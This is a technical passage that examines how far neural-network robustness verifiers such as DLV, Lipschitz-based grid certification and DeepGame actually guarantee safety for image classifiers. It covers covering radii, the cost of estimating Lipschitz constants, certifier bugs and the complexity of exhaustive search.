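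The reply also doesn't help with combinations of features. These lie inside the region the user chose, and a search that takes five dimensions at a time skips most of them. So even the weaker statement N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, which concerns only the points on the ladders, holds for these runs only if the features are independent, which Huang and colleagues assume but do not test.

These gaps matter when comparing DLV with other verifiers by network size. Huang and colleagues noted that Katz and colleagues had demonstrated Reluplex on networks with 300 ReLU units, while the MNIST network used to test DLV had 630,016. DLV ran on much larger networks, but it only evaluated them at selected points, which is possible for a network of almost any size.

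### Is DLV sound and complete?

Later surveys give conflicting answers. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reviews verification methods that might help to certify aircraft software. Its summary table marks DLV as both sound and complete, and lists it with a network of more than 138 million parameters. The only other methods with both marks are Reluplex and its successor Marabou, listed with networks of about 13,000 parameters, so an engineer using the table would have good reason to choose DLV.

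Vidot and colleagues call a verifier complete if it can verify every property that holds. DLV easily meets this definition, but Szász and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary attack can meet it too.

The soundness mark is therefore the important one. Vidot and colleagues base it on the assumption that images are discrete and on a complete search of the region with minimal manipulations. The mark is correct if a search meets both conditions.

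But the 138 million parameters belong to VGG16, which DLV did not search in that way. There it varied at most 20,000 hidden activations, in steps of 1.0 and in groups of five. The table entry therefore combines a theorem's guarantee with the scale of an experiment that did not meet the theorem's conditions. Huang and colleagues report no run that had both the guarantee and that scale.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* includes the missing condition. It describes the original DLV as always complete, and as sound when the search tree is minimal. This summarises Theorem 2 fairly, though splitting the dimensions into features adds another condition. The survey's own version of DLV builds its tree by a heuristic, which the survey acknowledges may not produce a minimal tree. The tree also has only two branches per dimension. With three or more dimensions, that is fewer than the 2ᵈ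 steps needed to surround a point, so the boxes leave gaps whether or not the tree is minimal.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey of verification methods, gives the most sceptical account, which is also the closest to what DLV did on images. It says that discretisation always risks missing violations unless it is fine enough to capture all the key points of the output, and that soundness is hard to guarantee.

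Both readings have some merit, because one fits the theorem and the other fits the tool. Theorem 2 gives a sound method for anyone who can supply minimal manipulations and search every ladder. With the settings that Huang and colleagues used for image networks, DLV is not a sound verifier, because it can report "safe" for a region that contains an adversarial example. It is reliable for falsification. Huang and colleagues come close to this view in their conclusion. They call the results encouraging because DLV sometimes found adversarial examples in seconds when it worked with few dimensions, but they describe the complexity of verification itself as prohibitive for larger images.

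## When does checking grid points settle the points between them?

Suppose a search has run a classifier on every grid input in a region and got the original label each time. What this proves about the rest of the region depends on which inputs the classifier can receive. If it only receives 8-bit images and the search moves in steps of one grey level, the grid contains every possible input in the region. If it can also receive real-valued inputs, we need a limit on how quickly its scores can change between grid inputs to rule out a different label there.

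### When only 8-bit images can arrive

Huang and colleagues justify discretisation by citing 8-bit values. These are the numbers in the image file, but programs commonly resize, crop or normalise an image before the network receives it.

The safest place for the grid is therefore the file. If the search alters the stored grey levels and runs the whole program on each altered file, it doesn't matter what the program does first, as long as the same file always gets the same label. (A program that crops at random fails this test, since one run per file no longer settles anything.)

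A search that works on the network alone has its grid at the network's input instead. The preprocessing determines whether one-level steps there still reach every input that an 8-bit file can produce.

| Step before the network | Effect on whole grey levels | Does a one-level grid at the network's input still suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising with fixed numbers | 256 levels become 256 other evenly spaced values | Yes, with the step rescaled to match |
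| Normalising by the image's own average and contrast | changing one pixel shifts all the values | No |
| Cropping at a fixed place | the remaining pixels keep their levels | Yes |
| Cropping around a detected object | changing one pixel may move the crop | No |
| Resizing by copying the nearest pixel | the copied pixels keep their levels | Yes |
| Resizing by averaging, without rounding | fractions of a level appear | No |
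| Resizing by averaging, then rounding to 8 bits | all values are whole levels again | Yes |

Averaging is the easiest case to overlook. If a program halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, a block with levels 100, 100, 100 and 101 becomes a pixel with level 100.25. A search that steps from 100 to 101 at the network's input misses that value, even though an ordinary file produces it. Steps of a quarter of a level would cover this kind of averaging, but other resizing methods use uneven weights and need finer steps.

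Fixed normalisation only changes the units. Dividing by 255 and then by 0.25, for example, turns one grey level into a step of about 0.016. If the divisor differs between colours, the grid step must differ too.

In some of the "yes" cases, the grid also includes inputs that no image file could produce. An enlarged image contains several copies or blends of each original pixel, and a grid at the network's input varies them separately. A failure found on the grid may therefore not correspond to any real image. A "safe" result still holds, because the grid includes all the inputs that real images can produce.

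The 8-bit assumption can also be false. A camera that records 12 bits per value has 4,096 levels, so its unit step is a sixteenth of an 8-bit one. If another program can pass decimals directly to the network, inputs can also fall between grey levels.

### A limit on how fast the scores change

For real-valued inputs, a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input, makes it possible to draw conclusions about the points between grid points. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses such constants to decide how fine the grid must be. This replaces the original framework's assumption of minimal manipulations with an inequality that a program can check.

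They scale every input value to lie between 0 and 1 and use the network's probabilities as scores. Each class c has a constant ħ_c, and for any two inputs x and y,

|score of c at y − score of c at x| ≤ ħ_c × (distance from x to y).

The distance can be L1, L2 or L∞. The derivation has three parts.

**Covering the region.** Let the grid have n dimensions and a step of τ. The grid input nearest to any given point differs from it by at most τ/2 in each dimension, so the distance between them is at most ½d(k,τ), where

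d(k,τ) = (nτᵏ)^(1/k)

is the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell in the norm Lₖ. It equals nτ in L1, √n·τ in L2 and τ in L∞. We can call ½d(k,τ) the covering radius, because balls of this radius around the grid inputs leave no gaps. For the picture of two grey pixels, (100, 150), and steps of 2, the worst-placed point is one like (101, 151), in the middle of four grid inputs. Its distance from each of them is 1 in L∞, 1.41 in L2 and 2 in L1.

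Wu and colleagues note that their results do not extend to L0. An input whose values all fall between grid steps differs from every grid input in all n places, however fine the grid is.

(Their covering lemma uses only grid inputs inside the region, which leaves small gaps at the edge. Take an L2 radius of 2 around (100, 150) and steps of 2. The point (101.4, 151.4) is in the region, but its nearest grid input, (102, 152), is not, and the nearest one inside is 1.52 away, beyond the covering radius of 1.41. Including the grid inputs up to one covering radius outside the region closes the gaps.)

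**Keeping the label constant around a grid input.** Let g be the margin at a grid input, ħ₁ the constant of its top class and ħ₂ the constant of a rival. Over a distance r, the top score can fall by at most ħ₁r and the rival's can rise by at most ħ₂r, so the margin shrinks by at most (ħ₁ + ħ₂)r. The label cannot change while this is less than g. Setting r to the covering radius gives the condition

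d(k,τ) ≤ 2g / (ħ₁ + ħ₂),

where ħ₂ belongs to the rival with the largest constant. The condition must hold at every grid input. (If the two sides are equal, the scores may tie at the edge of the ball, so a careful program would require strict inequality.)

**Bounding the maximum safe radius.** Let R be the maximum safe radius, meaning the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example, and let R_τ be the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. R can't exceed R_τ, since the grid's adversarial examples are adversarial examples. Now take the nearest adversarial example anywhere. Some grid input lies within ½d(k,τ) of it and, by the condition, has the same label. That grid input is therefore also adversarial, and it is at most R + ½d(k,τ) from the image. Together these give

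R_τ − ½d(k,τ) ≤ R ≤ R_τ.

This is Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues. A finite search finds R_τ, and the true radius is at most one covering radius smaller.

### How fine must the grid be?

Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest margin at any grid input is 0.5 and that ħ₁ + ħ₂ is 100 in every norm. The condition becomes d(k,τ) ≤ 0.01. In L∞, the step can be at most 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. In L2, the step for a 784-dimensional MNIST digit can be at most 0.01/√784 = 0.01/28, just under 0.00036 or about an eleventh of a grey level. The table gives the largest permitted step, in grey levels, for other image sizes.

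| Input dimensions | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST digit) | 2.55 | 0.091 | 0.0033 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 photograph) | 2.55 | 0.046 | 0.00083 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour photograph) | 2.55 | 0.0066 | 0.000017 |

The example favours L∞ because it assumes the same constant in every norm. A real network's L∞ constant is at least as large as its L2 constant and can be up to √n times as large, which is 28 times for a digit image. At that upper limit, both norms allow the same grid step. L∞ therefore never needs a finer grid than L2 for the same network, but its advantage may be much smaller than the table suggests.

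A Lipschitz constant can save work even if only 8-bit images matter, because it allows steps longer than one grey level. For the two-pixel picture with an L∞ radius of 4, steps of one level require checking 81 pictures. With steps of 3, the grid values are 97, 100 and 103 for the first pixel and 147, 150 and 153 for the second. Every whole-level picture in the region is then within one level of a grid input in both pixels. One level is 1/255, so the margin shrinks by at most 100/255, or 0.39. If all nine grid inputs have the original label and a margin of at least 0.5, those nine runs show that all 81 pictures have the original label.

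For a digit, by contrast, the L2 figure gives a step of an eleventh of a grey level, which puts about ten extra values between neighbouring levels for every pixel. Anyone concerned only with 8-bit files would do better to ignore the theorem and use unit steps.

### What does the theorem certify?

The condition must hold at every grid input, which is very restrictive. Suppose two neighbouring grid inputs, τ apart, are labelled "cat" and "dog". In n dimensions, the L2 covering radius is ½√n·τ, which is at least τ when n ≥ 4. The ball around the "cat" input then reaches the "dog" input, but the condition requires everything in that ball to be "cat". So for images, which in practice have more than four dimensions, the condition fails whenever two neighbouring grid inputs differ in class.

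The condition fails even sooner. The point halfway between the two neighbours is τ/2 from each, which is less than the L2 covering radius in two or more dimensions, so the condition at one neighbour would make this point "cat" and the condition at the other would make it "dog". The same is true in L1. In L∞ the balls are cubes that meet only at their faces, so the condition can hold if the "cat" and "dog" scores tie exactly along a shared face, but we have no reason to expect that of a trained network.

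A finer grid doesn't help when the boundary between two classes runs through the region. Some grid input always lies within one covering radius of the boundary, and its margin is too small to meet the condition. Smaller steps shrink the covering radius, but they also put grid inputs closer to the boundary, where the margins are smaller.

Ties aside, then, the condition can hold only if every grid input has the original label. When it holds, every input in the ball around each grid input also has that label. The balls cover the region, so the region is safe. This proves pointwise robustness for real-valued inputs, but the theorem does not establish the error limit in its conclusion. That limit concerns the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the condition fails whenever the grid contains one. When the grid contains none, we learn only that the maximum safe radius is greater than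 the radius of the region.

An obvious repair is to require the condition only at grid inputs that have the original label. The third part of the derivation needs no more than this, because a misclassified grid input is already adversarial. A lemma by Wu and colleagues relies on the same weaker condition. But the first objection still applies in L2. In four or more dimensions, the ball around an original-label grid input reaches its misclassified neighbour, so the weaker condition fails too. In L∞ the weaker condition can hold, but only if the class boundary does not enter any cell centred on an original-label grid input. A flat boundary that slants across the grid enters some of those cells, so the condition fails for such a boundary.

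We can still get useful limits on the maximum safe radius by applying the theorem to a smaller region. Suppose the condition holds at all the grid inputs needed to cover a radius of 0.5, and the nearest misclassified grid input is at a distance of 2. Then the maximum safe radius is between 0.5 and 2. The two limits need not be close together. The game-based search that Wu and colleagues build on the theorem also computes a lower and an upper limit separately.

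### Where does the constant come from?

All of this requires a numerical value for ħ₁ + ħ₂. Wu and colleagues assume that they know a constant, which need not be tight, and refer the reader to other tools for estimating one. In practice they choose the step directly. They are right that some constant exists for every network they studied, but that doesn't tell us whether the step they chose is small enough.

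Computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for all networks. Even approximating the constant is hard under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

The method that needs the least computation multiplies the constants of the individual layers. In L2, the constant of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which they can stretch a change in their input, and ReLU has a constant of 1. The product is a valid but usually loose upper limit. Suppose one layer multiplies its first number by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, while the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but no change grows by more than a factor of 10 because the two layers stretch in different directions.

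The excess grows with depth. Luo and colleagues cite a calculation that assumes the directions of greatest stretch in neighbouring layers are random and independent. Under that assumption, the product is too large by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 97 for the four pairs in a five-layer network. Real layers aren't independent, so dividing the product by this factor doesn't give a guaranteed limit.

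Luo and colleagues compare several alternatives.

| Method | How it works | Is the result an upper limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | multiplies the largest stretch of each layer | yes, if each factor is one |
| CLEVER | measures how steep the scores are at sampled points and extrapolates to the steepest | no, it is a statistical estimate |
| Fast-Lip | finds which ReLU units are always on or always off in the region, then bounds the slope | yes, for that region |
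| LipSDP | uses the fact that each activation function's slope has known limits, and solves a convex optimisation problem | yes |
| LipMIP | encodes a ReLU network as an integer programming problem | it is exact, for L1 and L∞ |

These methods trade speed against tightness. The product is the fastest and loosest, and LipMIP is the slowest and tightest. CLEVER, by contrast, may give a good idea of how robust a network is, but a proof can't use its number because its samples may miss the steepest point in the region.

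The sum ħ₁ + ħ₂ is also conservative, because it covers the case where the top score falls and the rival's score rises at their maximum rates in the same place and the same direction. A constant for the difference between the two scores is never larger than the sum and can be much smaller, for example when the scores tend to rise and fall together.

### An estimate that is too low

In the invented example, suppose that the true sum is 200 but an estimate gives 100. In L∞ we would choose a step of 0.01 and believe that the margin could shrink by at most 0.5 within a covering radius. It could shrink by 1.0, so a grid input with a margin of 0.5 might have an adversarial example within that radius. Every grid input would still pass the check, so we could not detect the mistake from the search.

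This has happened with published software. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program by Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz constants to certify single images without a grid. They trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy with no special measures for robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged.

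A bug in the program made it compute very small constants for the altered network. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and robust to any change of up to 1.58 in L2 distance. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified digits.

They also found a fault that would remain even if the code were correct. The program used power iteration to find how far each layer can stretch a change. Power iteration starts with a random direction and repeatedly applies the layer's weights and their transpose, which turns the direction towards the one the layer stretches most. The measured stretch is too small at every stage before the last.

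A layer that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 4 has a constant of 4. Power iteration, started halfway between the two directions, gives 3.54, 3.78 and 3.92, so stopping at any of these steps gives an underestimate. Tobler and colleagues use a newer method, Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above and is therefore safe to stop at any step. It repeatedly multiplies the weight matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then undoes the growth caused by the multiplication. For the same layer it gives 5, 4.28 and 4.05.

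Because of another bug, the program certified an output at any radius if all its scores were tied, even though such an output has a margin of zero. Tobler and colleagues could find inputs that produced such outputs.

### An estimate that is too high

An overestimate is safe, but the grid pays for it. The permitted step is inversely proportional to the constant. If the true sum in the example is 100 but a product of layer constants gives 10,000, the L∞ step falls from 2.5 grey levels to about a fortieth of one. (Wu and colleagues write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. It is the other way round, since a larger constant means smaller steps and therefore more points.)

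Some of the looseness in the Lipschitz bound is easy to remove. Luo and colleagues show that the exact L2 Lipschitz constant is ¼ for sigmoid and ½ for softmax, where earlier papers had used 1 for both. Wu and colleagues take their scores after softmax, so using the correct value halves a bound calculated by multiplying the layers' constants and doubles the permitted grid step.

Computing the constant for the region alone brings a larger gain. A constant for the whole network has to allow for its steepest behaviour on any input, but the grid theorem only needs one that holds in the region and just outside it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes a way to compute such local constants. The method works out which values the region can produce at each layer, and uses them to narrow the possible slopes of each unit. A ReLU unit that receives only positive sums throughout the region has a slope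 of exactly 1, and one that receives only negative sums has a slope of 0. Smaller regions leave fewer units whose slope could be either, so the constants become tighter.

Tighter methods bring their own risk of error. The original LipSDP came in several versions, and researchers later found counterexamples to the more general one. Anyone who relied on that version could have had a "proof" with an invalid Lipschitz constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) therefore uses only a restricted form, which still gives tighter bounds than multiplying layer constants.

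Tobler and colleagues went furthest in guarding against such errors. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about the code, and proved that its constants are never too small. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test digits for an L2 radius of 0.3 on a robustly trained network with eight hidden layers of 128 units. Leino and colleagues' unverified program certified 95.76%, so using safe constants barely lowered the result here. The certifier only handles fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which do poorly on harder images. Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 57.7%, and computing tight constants for it took hours.

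### Networks built to have a small constant

Designers can fix a network's Lipschitz constant in advance instead of estimating it once the network is finished. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on this approach. The usual design keeps the constant of every layer at or below 1, for example by using weight matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1, however many layers there are.

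In L2, the margin of such a network shrinks by at most √2 per unit of distance. If the margin is 0.5, a single run of the network certifies every point within 0.5/√2, or 0.35, of the image, without a grid. A grid is needed only for a larger region, and its step on an MNIST digit can then be 6.4 grey levels instead of 1/11 of a level. In effect, a grid search combines many of these single-run certificates, and it needs far fewer when each covers a larger region.

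A margin of 0.5 is harder to achieve when the scores can change only slowly. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, trained in the ordinary way, may have certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Its training has to reward large margins explicitly. Results have improved a good deal. Tobler and colleagues cite a best result of 78.1% of CIFAR-10 test images both classified correctly and certified at an L2 radius of 0.141, although the certifiers behind that figure did not have verified code.

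The approach is also hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind many recent image models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the output can change faster and faster as the input values grow, and no single constant covers all inputs. A finite constant may still exist for pixel values between 0 and 1, but we can't get it by multiplying constants that hold everywhere. Researchers have replaced attention with variants that do have a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design that most of this work uses.

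## How many images must be checked, and what if the search stops early?

If a classifier only ever receives 8-bit files, we can do without Lipschitz constants and check every image in the region whose pixel values are all whole numbers from 0 to 255. The obstacle is the number of images to check.

### Counting the images

The smallest L∞ ball that contains any altered 8-bit picture has a radius of one grey level. Within it, each value can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, so a picture with n values has 3ⁿ versions, including the original. That is nine for a picture of two grey pixels and about 10^374 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. With a radius of r levels, the count is (2r + 1)ⁿ, so a radius of 4 gives 9^784, or about 10^748, versions of the digit.

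(The true figures are somewhat lower, because a black pixel can't get any darker. If 600 of a digit's 784 pixels are black, a radius of one level leaves about 10^268 pictures, which is no more feasible.)

L0 balls are much smaller. To change exactly k grey pixels, we choose which k to change and then set each to one of its 255 other levels. For a 28 × 28 picture, this makes C(784, k) × 255^k pictures, where C(784, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from 784. A colour pixel has 256³ − 1, or about 16.8 million, other settings. The table assumes a program that classifies a million pictures a second, whatever their size, but large networks are slower.

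| Permitted change | Pictures to check | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel of an MNIST digit | 199,920 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 pixels of an MNIST digit | 2.0 × 10^10 | 5.5 hours |
| 3 pixels of an MNIST digit | 1.3 × 10^15 | 42 years |
| 4 pixels of an MNIST digit | 6.6 × 10^19 | 2.1 million years |
| 1 colour pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph | 1.7 × 10^10 | 4.8 hours |
| 1 colour pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph | 8.4 × 10^11 | 9.7 days |
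| every value of an MNIST digit by up to 1 level | 10^374 | 10^361 years |
| every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 1 level | 10^1,466 | 10^1,452 years |
| every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by up to 1 level | 10^71,820 | 10^71,807 years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the last three rows of the table. At a million images a second, checking every way to change the 28 pixels in one row of an MNIST digit by at most one level each takes 265 days. Two rows of pixels take 17 trillion years. In the same 265 days, a computer a thousand times faster could cover only 34 pixels instead of 28.

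Wu and colleagues prove more generally that an exact search of a region of size d with a grid step of τ takes time polynomial in d/τ and exponential in the number of dimensions. The degree of the polynomial is the number of dimensions, so refining the grid increases the count far more for images with more pixels. For the two-pixel picture with an L∞ radius of 4, halving the step from 2 levels to 1 raised the count from 25 to 81. For an MNIST digit, the same change multiplies the count by about 10^200.

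They also estimate that the search tree has roughly 1,000^20 (10^60) nodes for small images such as MNIST digits and 50,000^100 (10^470) for ImageNet photographs. Each node is a sequence of moves, so the same picture appears many times. For example, twenty changes to twenty different pixels can be made in 2.4 × 10^18 orders, all of which produce the same picture. A program can avoid this repetition by recording which pictures it has classified, but there are still far too many distinct pictures to check.

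### What does splitting the dimensions save?

DLV avoided checking this many images by searching small groups of dimensions separately. Huang and colleagues describe the reduction as replacing one problem of size 2^(d₁ + … + dₘ) with m problems of sizes 2^d₁, …, 2^dₘ, where dᵢ is the number of dimensions in group i. DLV allows three values per dimension, so in practice the base is 3.

A joint search over 150 dimensions has to check 3^150, or about 3.7 × 10^71, combinations. If we divide the dimensions into 30 groups of five, each group has 3^5 − 1 = 242 altered settings, for a total of 7,260. For DLV's MNIST search over 40 dimensions, using groups of five reduces the number of combinations from about 1.2 × 10^19 to 1,936.

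Searching pixels in separate groups can miss misclassifications. Suppose a classifier adds up the changes to four pixels and switches from "cat" to "dog" when the total reaches +3 levels. Each pixel can go up or down by one level or stay the same. If we search the pixels in two groups of two, neither group can raise the total by more than 2, so all 16 checks return "cat". A joint search of the 81 pictures finds five that the classifier labels "dog": the one with all four pixels raised, and the four with three raised and one unchanged.

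DLV can keep a setting from one group while it searches the next. In this example, doing so reveals the failure only if that setting raises the total, as three of the first group's nine settings do.

The split search misses every adversarial example here, even though each pixel contributes to the total regardless of the others and one could fairly call the features independent. The label depends on whether the total crosses a threshold, and no single group of pixels can shift the total far enough. With 30 equal groups, each can supply only a thirtieth of the possible shift. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of accumulation across pixels, so splitting is weakest against the failures their theory predicts.

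A better method is to record how far each group can reduce the margin and add up the reductions. In the example, each group can contribute 2 levels towards the threshold, and the total of 4 exceeds 3, so the method correctly flags the region as possibly unsafe. But it proves a region safe only if the groups' effects on the scores are additive, and in a ReLU network they generally aren't.

### Does a huge count make the problem hard?

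The counts give the number of runs needed to check every picture, but some regions with 10^374 pictures can be settled with far fewer. Suppose the classifier has no hidden layers, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. For any rival class, the picture in an L∞ ball that most favours it has every pixel moved as far as the ball allows in the direction that helps that class. A classifier with ten classes has nine rivals, so nine runs settle the whole region.

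This shortcut doesn't work for networks with hidden layers of ReLU units. *Reluplex* includes a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

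The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Each network input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the three terms of a condition have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU unit is enough to compute

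y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. "Not b" enters the sum as 1 − b. The network then adds up the y values. For m conditions, the total is m if all of them hold and at most m − 1 otherwise.

Adding a second class whose score is always m − ½ turns this into a classifier, which chooses the first class for exactly the inputs that satisfy every condition. If we start from an input in the second class, an adversarial example exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Every input value here is 0 or 1, as in a black-and-white picture, so the problem is still hard when the region is finite.

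The step that extends the proof to real-valued inputs contains a mistake. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, it computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This excludes nothing, and even x = ½ is allowed because it gives 0. If every input is ½, the three terms of each condition add up to 1.5, so the network accepts any list of conditions, even a contradictory one. Requiring the result to be exactly ε fixes the step, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that result.

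A later paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. It also points out that a real-valued solution can be checked quickly only if there is a limit on how many digits it needs. The revised version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves that such a limit exists, which the original argument had not done. This question doesn't arise for 8-bit images, because each pixel value takes only 8 bits.

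These results all concern the search for a failure. Verifying a region means showing that it contains no failure, and no short certificate for this is known in general. Problems of this kind belong to the class coNP, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. A proof that a region is safe may therefore be as long as the search itself.

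If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, this kind of hardness means that every method will be slow on some networks as they grow, but we can't infer from this whether a given MNIST network is one of them. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* notes that the translation from 3-SAT produces a very specific class of networks. The problem remains hard for much simpler networks, but those were also designed to make it hard, whereas training produces networks for another purpose.

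*Reluplex* is evidence that a search can take much less work in practice than in the worst case. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. The solver still proved several properties of networks of that size, early prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because it could ignore many of the units during the search.

For whole-level pictures, the hardness also depends on letting the number of changeable pixels grow. If that number is fixed at three, the number of images to check grows only with the cube of the number of pixels. Searching all three-pixel changes to an MNIST digit would still take 42 years, so polynomial growth doesn't guarantee a practical search.

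### Search as a game

If a search can't finish, its best result so far should still be useful. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, designed a search that can stop at any time. The method is black-box, meaning that it runs the network without inspecting its weights.

The method starts with SIFT, an image-processing algorithm that finds distinctive spots in a picture without using a neural network. Each spot has a position, a size and a strength. The method centres a bell-shaped probability distribution on each spot, so that it is more likely to pick pixels near the strong ones. The search is a two-player game in which the first player chooses a spot, and the second chooses pixels around it and whether to raise or lower their values. The experiments set each chosen pixel directly to its highest or lowest value.

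With one minute per image, the method was competitive with attacks that use the network's internal workings. It took less than a second to find some adversarial examples for YOLO, a real-time object detector.

Wicker and colleagues also write that the network is safe when the algorithm cannot find adversarial examples. This conclusion depends on the search eventually exploring the whole game, which they acknowledge may be impractical. A one-minute run that finds nothing doesn't guarantee that the network is safe.

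Wu and colleagues developed the idea into a tool called DeepGame, which bounds the maximum safe radius from above and below. It lowers the upper bound by finding adversarial examples and raises the lower bound by ruling out nearby images. In their version of the game, the first player chooses a feature, which is a set of dimensions, and the second raises or lowers one of those dimensions by τ. The game ends when the image becomes adversarial or leaves the region, and its result is the distance from the original. To find the maximum safe radius, both players try to minimise that distance, so they cooperate rather than compete.

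The players can choose a different feature at every turn, so they can reach every grid input. DeepGame's features therefore guide the search without excluding any combinations, whereas DLV's features do exclude some. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture divided into sky, trees, cat and grass. Changing the label requires altering three pixels if they are all in the sky or all in the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass, but only two if they can come from different features. A search of one feature at a time would put the nearest adversarial example at three pixels instead of two.

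(The same example illustrates their second problem, feature robustness. There the first player tries to prevent a misclassification by choosing the feature that is hardest to exploit, in this case the grass.)

**The upper limit** comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds part of the game tree in repeated rounds. In each round, the program walks down the tree to a picture it has not yet expanded, adds the possible next moves, and plays each one out at random until the game ends. It then passes the resulting distances back up the tree. On the next walk, it favours branches whose games ended with a picture close to the original, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited.

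The distance to any adversarial example the search finds is a valid upper limit on the distance to the nearest one, without a Lipschitz constant or any assumption about the grid. Further searching can only improve this limit, but there is no way to tell from the search how much further it could fall. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the best distance has not improved for a set number of rounds. That is a reasonable way to limit computing time, though a long run without improvement may only mean that the search has been covering the wrong region.

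**The lower limit** comes from the Admissible A* search. For each picture it has reached, the search adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining, then continues from the picture with the smallest total. The estimate must be "admissible", meaning it never exceeds the true remaining distance. DeepGame's estimate is the margin divided by ħ₁ + ħ₂, the distance within which the Lipschitz constants rule out a change of label. If the constants are too small, the estimate is too large and the search may skip the nearest failure.

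When the search has checked every picture up to a certain number of moves and found no failure, DeepGame raises the lower limit to the distance of that level of the tree. Wu and colleagues justify this by saying that all pictures on one level are equally far from the original. That is true in L1 as long as no move undoes an earlier one, but false in L2. Two steps in the same pixel give an L2 distance of 2τ, while one step in each of two pixels gives 1.41τ. After two complete levels, the nearest unchecked picture has one step in each of three pixels and lies only 1.73τ away, so a lower limit of 2τ would be too high.

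The estimate has the same flaw. Suppose the search has taken one step of size τ in one pixel, and an adversarial example lies one more step away in another pixel. Adding the two distances gives 2τ, but the adversarial example is only 1.41τ from the original in L2. The sum can therefore overestimate the L2 distance even when the Lipschitz constants are correct. A safer lower limit would be the distance from the original to the nearest image not yet checked.

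### How far did the limits close?

Wu and colleagues ran DeepGame on an MNIST image of a 4. After a few rounds, the upper limit on the L2 radius was 2.84 and the lower limit was 0.012, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Switching eight pixels from black to white moves the image by about the upper limit, while changing nine pixels by one grey level each moves it by about the lower limit. The true radius could be anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

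The paper describes 0.012 as a radius of absolute safety. Even without the problem with L2 distances, the level-by-level search only gives a lower limit on the distance to a misclassification among grid inputs. The paper's theorem requires subtracting the covering radius to get a limit for real-valued inputs. In L2, the covering radius of an MNIST grid is 14 steps, or 0.055 with steps of one grey level. This is larger than 0.012, so the search guarantees no safe radius for real-valued inputs.

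The lower limit also took longer to improve. A round of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes. A round of A* took minutes at first but could take hours once the tree had grown.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of dimensions by dividing the same picture into ten features and letting the search change between two and ten of them. They gave each run the same budget of 10 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the limits widened as they added features, as we would expect when the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

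The limits for feature robustness came closer together. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, the upper limit fell from 2.38 to 1.94, then 1.75 over three rounds. Above 1.75, every feature was vulnerable. The paper reports that at least one feature was still robust at a distance of 0.48. For a 70 speed limit sign, it reports that the tree search found at least one robust feature. But a tree search can only show that a feature is vulnerable, by finding an adversarial example in it. Unless the search tried every combination, it would be more accurate to say that it found no adversarial example in at least one feature.

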